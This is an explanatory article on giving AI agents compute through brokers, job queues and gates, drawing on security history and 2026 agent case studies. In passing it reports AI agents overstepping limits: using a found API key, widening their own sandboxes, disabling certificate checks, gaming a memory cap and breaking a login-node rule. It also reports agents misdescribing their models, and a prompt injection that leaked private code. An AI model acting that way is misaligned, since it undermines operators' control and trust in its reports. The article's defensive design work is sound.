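# Mediated compute access for AI agents: queues, allowlists and gates on side effects

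## What mediated compute access is

Mediated compute access is a way of letting an AI agent use computers without giving it the credentials for them. The agent writes a request, for example to train a small model for two hours, and a separate component checks the request, runs the job and returns the result. The usual, simpler alternative is for the agent to run commands itself with its user's permissions. Governments, as well as software teams, are now considering how much freedom to give agents. In May 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) and five partner agencies from the US, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK released joint guidance on adopting agents. CISA named risks including privilege escalation, in which a program gains permissions that nobody meant it to have, and gaps in accountability.

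### Agents, compute and credentials

A language model alone changes nothing on a computer. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a function that takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns probabilities for the next one. It becomes an agent when developers wrap it in a program that can act. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) lists an agent's parts as a model, tools, credentials and an objective. The program shows the model a list of tools, and the model produces a structured call that names a tool and its arguments. The program executes the call and adds the result to the model's input for the next call.

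Four kinds of compute matter most here. A shell is a text interface for running programs and managing files on a machine. A container is an isolated environment with its own files and software, and an operator can discard it after use. A GPU cluster is a group of machines, usually shared among many people, with the specialized processors needed for model training. A cloud account gives access to rented machines, storage and databases, and its owner pays for whatever runs there. According to *Sovereign Execution Broker* (He and Yu, 2026), agents already resize groups of cloud machines, deploy containers, configure firewalls and manage databases.

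A command takes effect through a credential, which is a password, key or token that a service accepts as proof of permission. Suppose a model produces a command to delete a folder in cloud storage. The surrounding program runs the command, which sends the cloud service a request with a stored token attached. The service checks that the token is valid and covers deletion, then deletes the folder. It does not check the reason for the request. A person may have asked for the deletion, the model may have misread its task, or a stranger's text on a web page may have steered it. *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) states the rule formally: a token stands for a set of privileges, and whoever holds the token may exercise all of them.

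That set is often far larger than the task requires. Parkinson and colleagues give the example of a coding assistant connected to GitHub. With a common type of broad token, the assistant can use about 40 tools, including 16 that can write, in every repository its user can access. Summarizing one repository's open issues requires only two read-only tools with access to that repository.

### Direct and mediated execution

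In direct execution, the agent runs commands itself, with credentials it holds, and they take effect at once. The deleted folder above is an example. Li and colleagues observe that by default a coding agent's output runs with the full authority of the person whose machine it is on, whether that output was prompted by the user's request, a tool's result or a downloaded extension. Approval prompts and sandboxes (restricted environments for running software) limit what the agent as a whole can do, but they don't give commands that come from untrusted text less privilege than its other commands.

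In mediated execution, the agent can only request an action, and a component outside its reach decides on the request and carries it out. To delete the same folder, the agent submits a request, and the folder stays where it is unless that component deletes it.

The component is a broker. It holds the credentials, checks each request against policy, and releases, refuses or holds it. He and Yu work through a case in which an agent has to open a firewall port for a new service:

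1. The agent proposes to open port 443 to one range of network addresses.
2. An admission service checks the proposal against company policy and issues a signed certificate for that change alone.
3. When the request to execute arrives, the broker compares the certificate with the request and with the current state of the network. If someone has shut down that part of the network in the meantime, the broker refuses.
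4. If everything matches, the broker creates a short-lived credential that covers this one change, makes the change and records the outcome.

The arrangement depends on two conditions outside the broker's code. The agent must hold no standing credentials (ones that remain valid between tasks) that let it change production systems. Those systems must also reject changes from every identity except the broker's and separately controlled emergency accounts for people. If either condition fails, the certificate cannot restrict the agent because, as He and Yu note, the agent can skip the broker and call the cloud service directly.

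A queue runner is a broker for compute jobs. The agent submits a job specification, a written request that might name a code version, a dataset, one GPU, a two-hour limit and a file of test scores as the expected output. The runner starts the job when a GPU becomes free, stops it if it reaches two hours, and returns the scores.

Many such jobs need little scrutiny because they leave behind only their results. A side effect is a change that outlasts the job or reaches beyond its workspace, such as overwriting a dataset that other teams use or sending an email. Temporary files that disappear with the container do not count.

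A gate holds a side effect until a rule, a model or a person releases it. In the dataset case, the job could write its changes to a separate copy, and the shared version would stay unchanged until the dataset's owner had reviewed the differences.

### The older ideas behind the designs

Little of this is new to computer security. In the early 1970s, the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and had to assume that some of them might write hostile programs. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) set out an expert panel's answer, the reference monitor. Every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program must pass the monitor's check against a list of what the program's user may do. The list can be a table with users and programs in the rows, files and devices in the columns, and permitted operations such as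 "read" or "write" in the cells.

Anderson set three requirements for any mechanism that implements the concept. It must be tamper-proof, because a check that an attacker can alter is worthless. It must always be invoked. If designers suspend it for some programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus and have to meet the same standard. And it must be small enough to analyze and test completely, because otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case.

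The Honeywell HIS 635, a commercial system of the day, is an example of failure. Its hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory. But to read or write a device, a program had to call the operating system, most of which ran with that memory check switched off, so the check was not always invoked. Treating the operating system itself as the checking mechanism would not have solved the problem, because at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions it was much too big to verify, and penetration tests had repeatedly broken into it.

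The same three requirements rule out using written instructions instead of a broker. A developer can tell an agent in its prompt never to delete shared data, and this may well make deletion rarer. But the model receives the prompt in the same stream of text as web pages and tool results, and it cannot reliably tell them apart. Li and colleagues judge that rules in a prompt meet none of Anderson's requirements. A broker can meet all three, but one that accumulates hundreds of policy rules and special cases starts to have the same size problem as the Honeywell system.

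Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) turned this thinking into a list of design principles in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, and two of them appear in every design for mediated access. One is complete mediation, which means that "every access to every object must be checked for authority." The principle also applies during startup, recovery and maintenance, when designers are tempted to make exceptions. Under it, designers should also be suspicious of any system that saves time by remembering an earlier decision, because permissions may have changed. For a similar reason, He and Yu's broker rechecks the network just before acting.

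Least privilege means that every program and user should have only the privileges that the job requires. This limits the damage from an accident and leaves fewer programs to examine when something goes wrong. In practice, systems often grant far more. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's analysis in which identities in cloud systems used only 1% of their permissions, and another study in which 99.8% of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows had more permissions than they needed. Agents make least privilege harder to follow because their needs change from one task to the next. A read-only token is enough to summarize a repository's issues, but if the user then asks the agent to fix a failing build, it needs write access to the code.

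The 1975 paper describes a rough precursor to the gate. Saltzer and Schroeder define a "prescript" as a rule that someone must follow before gaining access, which gives a person a chance to judge whether the access is necessary.

The last of the older ideas comes from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), which tells a "nearly true" story about an accident in about 1977 at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The company's compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions, had permission to write to its own directory, where it stored usage statistics. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. The company's billing records were in the same directory, and one user named the billing file. The user didn't have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system let it overwrite the records with debugging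 output, and the billing information was lost.

Hardy traces the fault to the compiler running with authority from two sources, its own license and its user's permissions, with no way to indicate which one it was using for a given file. No single line of its code was wrong. A confused deputy is a program that is misled into misusing its own authority, as this compiler was. *Proof-of-Continuity* reduces the pattern to four conditions: the user lacks a privilege, the deputy has it, the user sends the deputy a request, and the deputy exercises the privilege because of that request.

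Agents can easily become confused deputies. In an example from *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026), an employee without access to the personnel database asks an agent for everyone's salary, and the agent, which does have access, looks them up. The request can also come from an attacker who is not a user, through a prompt injection, in which the attacker plants instructions in material that the agent will read, such as a web page or a file. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) sums up the result: "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended." *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) considers every agent that acts on behalf of a chain of delegators a potential confused deputy.

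A broker is also a potential confused deputy, and arguably a more dangerous one, because it holds the credentials that the agent has given up. For example, a queue runner might be able to write anywhere in a lab's shared storage and take the location for a job's output from the job specification. If an agent enters the path of another team's trained model, the runner will overwrite the model. This is almost the same bug Hardy described, and his remedy also applies. He proposed that the user hand the compiler a capability, an unforgeable token that identifies one file and permits its use. A runner can likewise write each job's output with a credential that covers only the submitting agent's folder.

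### Confinement and authorization

Two questions about any broker are easy to run together. One is whether every effect has to pass through it, which is a question of confinement. The other is whether it releases the right ones, which is a question of authorization. The split follows Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *KAIROS*, a paper on a monitor for coding agents. (In Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary, "confinement" has a narrower meaning: letting a borrowed program use data while ensuring that it cannot release the data.)

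Hempel and colleagues break confinement down into three guarantees: every effect that leaves the agent's environment passes the monitor, no effect becomes irreversible before the monitor releases it, and no effect that the monitor refuses becomes visible outside. These guarantees hold even if the agent is fully hostile and the monitor makes bad decisions. They depend on a few assumptions, including that there is no unmonitored channel to the outside and that the monitor and its host machine work correctly.

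Authorization has no comparable guarantee. It depends on what the person who set the task intended, which people can rarely specify fully in advance. A policy can also approve each step of a plan without accounting for the steps' combined effect.

A reported attack on GitHub users shows how a system could confine an agent and still fail at authorization. Parkinson and colleagues describe a malicious instruction in a public repository that led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish their contents. Suppose a broker had held the user's token and been the agent's only route to GitHub, but its policy had allowed everything the token allowed. Every read and write would have passed through the broker, which would have approved them all, and the private code would still have become public.

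A forgotten access token can cause the reverse failure. Suppose a company writes an excellent policy, under which its broker refuses every request to copy private code to a public place, but the agent's container still has an old token in a configuration file from before the company installed the broker. An agent that finds the token can publish the code directly. The broker has made no wrong decision, because no request reached it, and its log contains no trace of the leak.

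These failures call for different repairs. Engineers can fix the forgotten key by finding and closing a path, and they can search for such paths without knowing anything about the agent's task. Fixing the permissive policy means deciding which uses of GitHub are legitimate, and the new policy could still allow harmful effects or could block useful work. A broker that refused everything would never release a harmful effect, but nobody could get any work done with it. Confinement makes authorization mistakes easier to handle, because every effect then passes a known point where Hempel and colleagues' monitor, or a person, can still stop it.

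## How a job queue runs an agent's experiments

Research groups usually have more people than GPUs, so many of them share the GPUs through a queue. A researcher writes a script, states how many GPUs it needs and for how long, and submits it to a scheduler, which starts the job once enough hardware is free. Many research clusters use Slurm, an open-source scheduler. A queue runner for AI agents can reuse most of this machinery, but it has to be stricter. An ordinary cluster lets users run any code they like in their own accounts, and relies on those users being accountable people.

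### From request to result

Suppose an agent has to improve a small language model. It has prepared a dataset and a script for fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on new examples. It expects the training to take a little under 6 hours on 4 GPUs.

The agent first writes a job specification, which lists the version of the code, the dataset, the starting model, the 4 GPUs, a 6-hour limit and the outputs to keep, here the new model weights and a training log. The code version has to be exact because the agent can keep editing its script while the job waits. If the specification only pointed to a folder, the runner could check one program and later run another.

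An exact version also makes the result traceable. *Athanor* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which agents post-train language models, turning raw models into usable assistants. For every checkpoint, or saved copy of a model's weights, the system records which job wrote it, which data and earlier checkpoints went into it, and the state of the agent's code when the job started.

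The runner then validates the specification by checking that the code and data exist, that this agent may use them, and that the outputs will go to the agent's own folder. A malformed request should fail here, within seconds, rather than hours later on a GPU. The runner should also record the request before acting on it. Athanor does this, so if a machine fails, the record still shows what the agent asked for.

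The next step is to estimate the cost. Four GPUs for 6 hours is 24 GPU-hours, which costs $83.76 at $3.49 per GPU-hour. Zhou and colleagues used this price, the median on-demand rental price for their class of GPU across 41 cloud providers in early October 2026. Prices differ a lot. *ComputeWise* (Pakhomov, Pakhomova and colleagues, 2026), a study of how agents waste GPU time, assumes $6.88 per hour for an Nvidia H100, and at that rate the same job costs $165.12.

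The estimate is the most the GPUs can cost for one run, if the runner enforces the time limit. If training finishes after four and a half hours, the job uses 18 GPU-hours and costs $62.82. But if the job crashes in the fifth hour and the agent resubmits it, the total cost could nearly double, so the runner also has to compare each estimate with the agent's remaining overall budget.

The job now waits for 4 free GPUs, and on a busy cluster it can wait longer than it runs. In *RSI Arena*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran ten agents on a shared cluster, where one eight-GPU job queued for 30 hours and 43 minutes.

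When the GPUs are free, the runner starts the job with its own credentials, so the agent never logs in to the GPU machine. But the agent wrote the job's code, which can read whatever is in its environment. If the runner's credentials are there, the agent has them too. Huang and colleagues mention that in an earlier benchmark, PostTrainBench, some agents found an API key and used it to generate training data. A safer runner gives the job a container with read access to the dataset, write access to one output folder, and nothing else.

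While the job runs, the runner measures its time and memory and stops it at the 6-hour limit. Afterwards it collects the outputs named in the specification. Any test scores among them are only as reliable as the program that produced them, which may be the agent's own script. In Athanor, a service outside the agent's sandbox evaluates each model with a fixed copy of the test program. The agent receives the scores and the graded answers but can't change the grading.

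Finally, the runner reports back to the agent. The agent doesn't have to stay active while a job runs, because the job belongs to the runner and continues even if the agent's session ends. In Athanor, a message wakes the agent when a job changes state. Zhou and colleagues report that an agent's median turn took 4 seconds, while one common type of training job took 1.6 hours. Agents spent 87% of their session time waiting for jobs, and a waiting session used no tokens.

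### Where a person can step in

A job is always in exactly one state, and only the runner can change that state. The job normally goes from submitted to queued, running, collecting and finished. It can also end as refused, cancelled, failed or timed out. On some clusters the scheduler can preempt a job, taking back its GPUs for other work and often returning the job to the queue. A runner meant to support oversight also needs a held state, in which a job waits for a decision.

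| Transition | What the runner does | What a person can do |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted to queued, held or refused | Validates the specification, estimates the cost and records the request | See the request and its estimate; set the rules for all three outcomes in advance |
| Held to queued or refused | Keeps the job out of the queue | Read the code, lower the GPU count or the time limit, then approve or refuse |
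| Queued to running | Assigns GPUs and starts the job | Move the job up or down, change it, or withdraw it |
| Running to collecting | Lets the program finish within its limits | Watch its log and spending, shorten its limit, or stop it |
| Running to failed, timed out, cancelled or preempted | Ends the program, frees the GPUs and records the reason | See the reason; decide whether the agent may try again |
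| Collecting to finished | Copies the named outputs, runs the tests and reports to the agent | Inspect the outputs before the agent or anyone else can use them |

Slurm already supplies several of these controls. An administrator can hold a waiting job, change its time limit or cancel it.

Intervening later in this process wastes more compute. Cutting the example job to 2 GPUs while it is still in the queue wastes nothing. Stopping it after five hours wastes 20 GPU-hours, or $69.80, except for any work saved in checkpoints. A person can change the code only before the job starts, and the runner must then validate the specification again because its earlier check applied to a different program. Stopping a job also can't undo anything it has already overwritten or sent elsewhere.

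All of this assumes that someone has time to look. Athanor's agents ran 500 jobs in 104 hours, or one every twelve and a half minutes. In RSI Arena, ten agents ran 5,391 jobs in 144 hours, or one every 96 seconds. Nobody could read the code for every job at that rate, and a person who had to approve them all would probably soon do so without reading it.

Earlier versions of Zhou and colleagues' Athanor had an approval step for every experiment, a fixed form for every training recipe and a central scheduler. In their experience, these constrained stronger agents more than they helped. They give no measurements and were judging research progress, not safety, so this is weak evidence about the value of approvals. But the number of jobs alone suggests that rules should handle ordinary jobs and people should review the exceptions. An operator might automatically queue any job under 50 GPU-hours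 that reads only approved datasets and has no network access. The 24 GPU-hour example would then start without a person's approval, and a request for 64 GPUs over a weekend would go to the held state.

### Shared GPUs and separate keys

The agents in RSI Arena ran on ten frontier models, and each spent up to six days post-training the same base model from Nvidia. They shared 64 GPUs, scheduled by Slurm. Each agent could hold up to 16 at once, 8 of them preemptible, so at full demand they would have needed 160 GPUs. Each also had a budget of 1,000 GPU-hours and $300 for its own model calls, 400 GiB of storage, and a 24-hour limit per job.

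Huang and colleagues split each agent across two machines. The agent's commands ran on its own virtual machine, which had an account on the Slurm cluster. The agent loop, the program that calls the model and passes on its commands, ran on a separate management machine, which also held the API keys. An agent could therefore delete or rewrite everything on its own machine and still not reach the keys. The platform charged every model call and GPU-hour to the agent's budget and stopped jobs that broke the limits. The separation covered model calls and GPUs but not the internet, which agents could reach directly from their own machines.

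About 73% of the 5,391 jobs completed, 12% were preempted, 8% were cancelled and 6% failed. The jobs used 6,905 GPU-hours in total. People could follow the agents' actions on a livestream and end a session, but their most instructive intervention concerned a rule rather than a single job.

Partway through the six days, staff noticed a sharp fall in GPU use. Slurm's records showed that jobs were reserving large amounts of ordinary machine memory, which did not count against an agent's budget. Once a machine's memory is fully reserved, no other job can start there, even if some of its GPUs are free. On one machine, four single-GPU jobs from one agent had each reserved 120 GB, which left four GPUs idle and blocked another agent's job. In the 24 hours before staff acted, eight agents had submitted 427 jobs with memory requests above 64 GB per GPU.

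Staff capped memory at 64 GB per GPU. One minute later, the agent running on Grok 4.7 changed its evaluation jobs from one GPU with 80 GB to two GPUs with 120 GB. The new request obeyed the cap but took twice as many GPUs. An estimate of what a job uses therefore has to include every resource that can run short, because agents will use a lot of whatever it leaves out. The episode also shows how people can control a fast queue in practice. Staff read the queue's records and changed one rule for all ten agents, without having to judge any of the 427 jobs.

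A job's final state also affected whether an agent could submit the resulting model for judging. The agent had to name a checkpoint and the completed job that had trained it. One agent couldn't submit a checkpoint because its job had hit the 24-hour limit, and another had cancelled the job that produced its best checkpoint. The rule could exclude good work, but it tied each submitted model to a job that the platform had recorded as complete. These records are useful because agents' own accounts can be wrong. Huang and colleagues found errors in some of the agents' descriptions of their models, including the amount of training and the hardware.

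Athanor served a smaller team of four agents, all running on Claude Opus 5.5. Each agent had a machine with eight GPUs, and they worked together on a model with 4 billion parameters. In 104 hours they raised its average score on six kinds of task from 15.9 to 67.3, slightly above the 66.5 of the developer's own post-trained version.

Zhou and colleagues divided authority among three parties. The agents chose the data, methods and experiments. Services outside their sandboxes ran the jobs and evaluations and kept the record. The operator, who could be a person or an agent acting for one, set the goal and the method of measurement, decided how long the campaign lasted, and kept the machines running. The operator could see everything but gave no research advice.

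Of the 500 jobs, 26 failed, mostly because of errors in the agents' own programs. Jobs held the GPUs for 3,086 of the 3,315 available GPU-hours, or 93%, but by the GPUs' own measurements they were computing for only about 75% of the available time. The GPU time cost about $10,800 at $3.49 an hour, and the agents' model calls cost about $1,074. The cloud platform took back three of the four machines during the campaign. Each time, the operator restarted the agent's session on a new machine from the saved record, and the campaign lost only 23 GPU-hours of work in total to these interruptions.

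These results show that mediated execution doesn't have to slow agents down. Athanor's agents could reach the evaluator only through a service they didn't control, and GPUs sat idle waiting for their agents for less than 1% of the GPU-hours. But no job in Athanor waited for a person's approval, so the results don't show how much that would slow agents down.

### A queue built for throughput

AlphaLab, a research system from the bank Morgan Stanley, has the most automatic of the three queues. The system gives different roles to copies of a language model (Hogan, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *ALPHALAB*). A Strategist proposes experiments, and Workers write the code, analyze the results and repair failures. The Dispatcher, an ordinary Python program that never calls a model, sits between them.

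About every 30 seconds, the Dispatcher checks which GPU jobs have finished, updates their states and gives free Workers the most urgent tasks. Each experiment moves through the states queued, implement, execute, analyze and done. A failed experiment goes to a fix state, and the Dispatcher abandons it after two unsuccessful repairs. Repairs have the highest priority because they can keep GPU time already used from being wasted, followed by analysis, because the Strategist needs the results, and then new experiments. A campaign of up to 50 experiments on four H100s took 12 to 48 hours and cost $150 to $200 in model calls.

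This approach uses GPUs well. In a contest to train a small language model in 20 minutes, AlphaLab with GPT-5.2 reached a 22% lower error than a single attempt by the same model. People can watch a dashboard and chat with the Strategist, and Hogan and colleagues expect users to do so in practice. But the researchers left people out of the reported campaigns to make the comparisons fair, so the Dispatcher queued, started and monitored experiments without human involvement.

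The queue has no state in which an experiment waits for a decision. Before a job goes to the GPUs, a Worker runs a short test and a check on real data, which can show that the code works but not whether anyone would want it to run.

Agents can also reach the cluster without going through the Dispatcher. Each agent has a shell and can do anything a person could do from the same account, including managing Slurm jobs, so even a perfect Dispatcher policy would not confine the agents. Hogan and colleagues list the lack of sandboxing among the system's limitations.

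A job queue can run smoothly even when the experiments in it are failing or being scored incorrectly, as happened in two campaigns. In one, a Worker repairing a failed experiment introduced an indentation error into a file that all experiments shared, and every later experiment failed at launch. A Supervisor, another copy of the model that steps in when more than 40% of recent experiments have failed, eventually found and corrected the line, but by then the campaign had used up its budget. In the other, a small model, GPT-5.1-mini, ran 33 experiments with a faulty scoring formula that gave values from zero to infinity. The model identified the problem in its notes only after its budget was gone.

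These accidents wasted money and did no wider harm. But the same access would have let a Worker damage anything its account could write to, and nothing would have caused the Dispatcher to stop.

To turn AlphaLab's queue into mediated execution, its developers would first have to let only the Dispatcher's identity submit jobs to Slurm and have Workers write their code in containers without cluster credentials. Each experiment should have write access only to its own folder. The shared test code should be read-only for Workers, so that a person, or at least a separate test, has to accept any repair they propose. This review would probably have caught the indentation error before it reached other experiments.

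Between "implement" and "execute," the Dispatcher should lock the code version, check the job against limits set by a person, and hold any job that falls outside them. People also need to be able to pause or stop the Dispatcher directly. A chat message to the Strategist is a weaker control because it works only if the model interprets it correctly and acts on it.

The system also needs a record that no agent can edit, so that people can find out afterwards what happened. AlphaLab's milestone reports, which appear after every 15 analyzed experiments and flag suspicious results, are useful summaries, but an agent writes them, so they should only supplement this record. Finally, any action that affects something outside the experiment's folder, such as a change to shared data, needs its own gate. None of these additions requires a person to approve routine experiments, and most jobs could pass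 through the Dispatcher as quickly as they do now.

### Schedulers and wasted GPU time

Saving GPU time could be another reason to use a queue. Pakhomov and colleagues tested this on nine research tasks, most of them with four simulated H100s. The simulator replays recorded runs, so an eight-hour job takes eight hours and returns the original run's numbers. Because the correct answer to each task is known in advance, they could work out which jobs an agent needed to run.

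Across eight models with no help, GPUs spent 52% of their time on work needed for the answer and 22% on unneeded work, and were idle for the remaining 26%. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 had to choose among nine candidate optimizers, which are methods for adjusting a model's weights during training. Within half an hour, the results showed that eight of them couldn't meet the task's criteria, but Opus ran all 50 available training runs to the end. It kept its GPUs busy 93% of the time and gave the right answer after 19 hours. A careful schedule would have taken 4 hours. The model calls cost about $2 and the GPU time about $520.

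Pakhomov and colleagues then gave two of the models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, a scheduler that worked like Slurm. It started jobs in the order they were submitted and fitted later ones into free GPUs.

| Share of GPU time (Haiku and Sonnet) | No help | With the scheduler |
|---|---|---|
| GPU free although a job could have started | 5.9% | 2.6% |
| GPU idle with no job to start | 22.4% | 21.5% |
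| Work that the answer didn't need | 21.3% | 24.6% |

The scheduler halved the kind of waste schedulers are meant to prevent, but unneeded work grew, and needed work stayed at about half of the total. In the optimizer task, three of the six runs without help launched fewer than the 50 available training runs, while every run with the scheduler launched 49 or 50. Submission order also left GPUs idle. Two of the tasks included an 8.1-hour evaluation, far longer than the others, that came late in the agents' lists. With the scheduler, its median start moved from 4.0 hours into the run to 5.4, and the other GPUs sat idle while it finished.

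Pakhomov and colleagues kept only tasks on which agents still wasted GPU time even when they had a scheduler and an instruction to keep the GPUs busy, so these percentages don't estimate how much GPU time agents waste in general. A scheduler helped a great deal on simpler lists of jobs, where every job was necessary. On fourteen short jobs, it cut Sonnet's time from 1.45 to 1.08 times that of the best schedule, though the second figure rests on two runs.

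On the harder tasks, it helped to use information that an ordinary scheduler doesn't have. In a further experiment, the agent had to write a plan before any job started, stating what each job was for and which early result would make other jobs unnecessary. A program then started the jobs and woke an agent to judge each important result when it arrived. In one run, a candidate method scored 59.96 on a short test, against 62.42 for the method it had to match. Seven seconds later the agent rejected it, and the program stopped one running job and removed two from the queue, including the 8.1-hour evaluation. Across five models, this arrangement removed 82% of the time spent beyond what a careful schedule would need. This figure is probably somewhat too high, because Pakhomov and colleagues adjusted the program on the same nine tasks.

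A job specification could include the same information, which would help human reviewers as well as the runner. The specification for the fine-tuning job might state that the run is worth continuing only if the new model beats the old one on a short test after 30 minutes. If it doesn't, the agent or a person can stop the job after 2 GPU-hours, at a cost of $6.98 instead of $83.76.

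## Direct execution and queued execution compared

An agent that uses a queue may still be able to execute commands directly, as AlphaLab's agents could. On many research clusters, agents run in their user's account and submit jobs with Slurm's `sbatch` command. The account also lets them delete files, open network connections and start programs on the login node, the shared machine where people edit files and submit work. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026), a paper on security for these clusters, points out that a cluster verifies who its users are and what they own, but not whether an agent's actions still serve the user's task.

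### Five things an overseer needs

Suppose an agent has written a script, `clean.py`, to remove duplicate records from a dataset that a whole lab shares. The person overseeing the agent may want to review the run before it starts, refuse or limit it, stop it partway, or reconstruct afterwards what it did.

In direct execution, the person sees the script before it runs only if they watch the agent's session or the agent's own software asks for permission. A queue gives them time to read the code first, because the job specification fixes the exact code and nothing runs until the runner starts the job. Reading the code isn't always enough, because `clean.py` could download another program while running or take its settings from a file that nobody has checked. *A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents* (Metere, 2026) describes a gate that checks every command an agent uses to launch a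 job. The gate controls which program runs but not its parameters or input files, so an approved program can still compute the wrong thing.

In direct execution, whether a command is refused depends mostly on file permissions, which give the agent all of its user's access. A runner can apply rules that file permissions can't express, such as refusing jobs once the agent has used up its weekly budget. *Diamond Agent* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a broker for several supercomputers in which an agent can propose the resources for a job, but fixed rules check authorization, credit, running time and compliance with each site's policies. But a runner can only accept or refuse a whole job. Once it has accepted `clean.py`, only the restrictions on the job's container can block a particular deletion.

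Slurm limits the time and hardware of every job, including those that agents submit directly. An agent can avoid these limits by running the script on the login node, which a queue runner prevents by giving the agent no account there. But the limits only restrict how much compute a job uses, and deleting a dataset takes so little that `clean.py` could finish within even a one-minute limit.

When an agent executes commands directly, the programs it starts may keep running after its session ends. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's Center for High Throughput Computing (CHTC) warns users that agents' background services can keep consuming resources after the user has finished. A runner has a list of the jobs it started, so a person can cancel them all at once. But if `clean.py` was overwriting the dataset in place, cancelling it may leave a mixture of old and new records.

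Reconstructing what an agent did is difficult when it shares an account with its user, because the system's records name only the account. *Towards Efficient HPC Systems for Agents* (Zheng, Marthen and colleagues, 2026) measured agents' activity on a Harvard cluster and had to infer which processes belonged to agents by tracing each one back to the program that started it. A runner can record which agent submitted which code and why the job was allowed to start. That record doesn't show which files the script opened or what it sent over the network, unless the container logs those too.

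A queue therefore controls how a job starts and ends, but the container has to control what the job does while it runs. CSCS, the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre, warns that most sandboxes restrict an agent only on the machine where it runs, while the jobs it submits to Slurm run without those restrictions. If an operator blocks an agent from reading a private folder, a job the agent submits could still read it.

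### Instructions and enforcement

Instructing an agent to use the queue does not ensure that it will. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, Safdar and Saadeldin (2026) had a single agent design image-recognition models for about ten weeks, during which it submitted about 150 jobs and used roughly 2,400 GPU-hours. Its written instructions prohibited training on the login node, but it broke this rule early in the project. (The paper mentions one violation in its description of the computing setup and two attempts in its list of failures.) Safdar and Saadeldin then added a wrapper script that rejected training commands outside a Slurm job, and they report that this fixed the problem.

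The same agent sometimes mistook queued jobs for running ones and drew false conclusions about their results. Another wrapper fixed this by reducing the scheduler's output to "queued", "running" or "finished".

This was one run by one agent, and there was no comparison run without the instruction, so the instruction may well have prevented other violations. But a single violation can matter on a machine that hundreds of people share. The wrapper has to recognize a training command, so it can stop a careless agent but probably not one looking for a way around it.

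Zheng and colleagues saw similar behavior across many users at Harvard. Agents ran computations on login nodes and production work on machines reserved for tests. Some responded to obstacles such as permission errors by weakening safeguards, for example by turning off certificate checks or widening their own sandbox. Others made mistakes. The deletion command `rm -rf $VAR/` ran with an empty variable in 3.5% of its uses, and an empty variable points the command at the top of the file system instead of at one folder. An instruction to delete only one's own files wouldn't prevent that error, because the agent may have intended a legitimate deletion.

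*OpenAgentFlow* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of stopping 172 prohibited actions. The researchers' own checking system stopped 164. Instructions in the prompt stopped none, because the actions already existed when the test began and a prompt has no further effect at that stage. The test therefore doesn't measure how often agents obey instructions, but it illustrates why a system needs a check after the model has produced its command.

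Users can also override instruction files, deliberately or not. In the talk *YOL-No*, Ross (2026) of the Wisconsin center gave the example of a user who creates a subfolder with its own instruction file, which tells the agent to ignore the main one.

### The load on a shared queue

Agents that use the queue can still strain it. Zheng and colleagues collected logs from the Harvard cluster between July 7 and August 1, 2026. People running agents made up 19.5% of observed users but accounted for 55.8% of job submissions and 42.7% of GPU-hours.

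| | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Commands per minute (median) | 3.53 | 0.17 |
| Jobs cancelled | 10.3% | 2.3% |
| Jobs finished within one minute | 32.7% | 9.3% |
| Scheduler queries per job | 3.18 | 1.87 |

All of this adds work for the scheduler, the central program that accepts and cancels jobs, answers queries about them and decides which to start next. For every 1,000 jobs, agents made 3,180 queries and cancelled 103 jobs, while people made 1,870 queries and cancelled 23. Agents made 1.7 times as many queries per job, but the difference in total load is larger because they also submit more jobs. Based on the shares above, the average user with an agent submitted about five times as many jobs as the average user without one, which implies about nine times as many queries.

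Many of these queries come from loops that repeatedly check whether a Slurm job has finished. An agent can write such a loop in a single line of code. A loop that checks an hour-long job every five seconds makes 720 queries. As the queue gets longer, each job waits longer and its loop makes more queries, so the load grows faster than the number of jobs. Among high-volume users, agents made up to 14 times as many queries per job as people did.

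Cancellations add to this because Slurm has to rank a job, perhaps start it, and clean up after it, then do the same for its replacement. Agents resubmitted after most cancellations, which suggests that they use the queue to try things out.

That isn't necessarily bad practice. Stopping a hopeless run early saves GPU time, and the agents that Pakhomov and colleagues tested wasted a lot of it by letting such runs continue. Agents at Harvard also responded better than people when a job ran out of memory. They resubmitted it with the same memory request only 3% of the time, compared with 40% for people. Researchers who use agents may do different work from those who don't, so the agents may not be the cause of every difference in the table.

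A queue runner can remove most of the polling by waking the agent when a job finishes, as Athanor does. Xie and colleagues' system works the same way. In two tests of it, the remote work took 37 and 84 minutes, and the model made no status calls during either. The system's monitoring service still has to query the clusters, but at a rate its operator sets.

### University policies and separate accounts

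Universities disagree about how much of this activity to allow. The University of Arizona's *Policy on the Use of Artificial Intelligence Agents and Autonomous Workflows* prohibits letting an agent keep acting, without human approval of each action, until it reaches a goal. Its shorter page, *Agentic AI*, applies this rule to the queue by barring agents from creating, submitting, modifying or operating jobs without the user's explicit approval. Safeguards that exist only in a prompt don't count as human oversight. Ordinary model training is still allowed, as are coding assistants if the researcher controls what runs.

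The case for Arizona's rule is that an agent's mistakes on a shared cluster can harm many people besides its user. The university is concerned that agents could submit large numbers of jobs or delete data, and that their behavior may be hard to reconstruct after an incident. Its policy lets staff stop a suspicious process before asking about its purpose. The rule also ties each approved action to a person and needs no new software.

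But the rule would exclude Safdar and Saadeldin's project and Athanor, whose agents ran 500 jobs under enforced controls without approval for each job. Zheng and colleagues argue that a full ban on agents would lose their benefits and be hard to enforce, since agents use the same shell and scheduler as people. Arizona's narrower ban has the same enforcement problem. In addition, people who must approve every job may soon stop reading what they approve.

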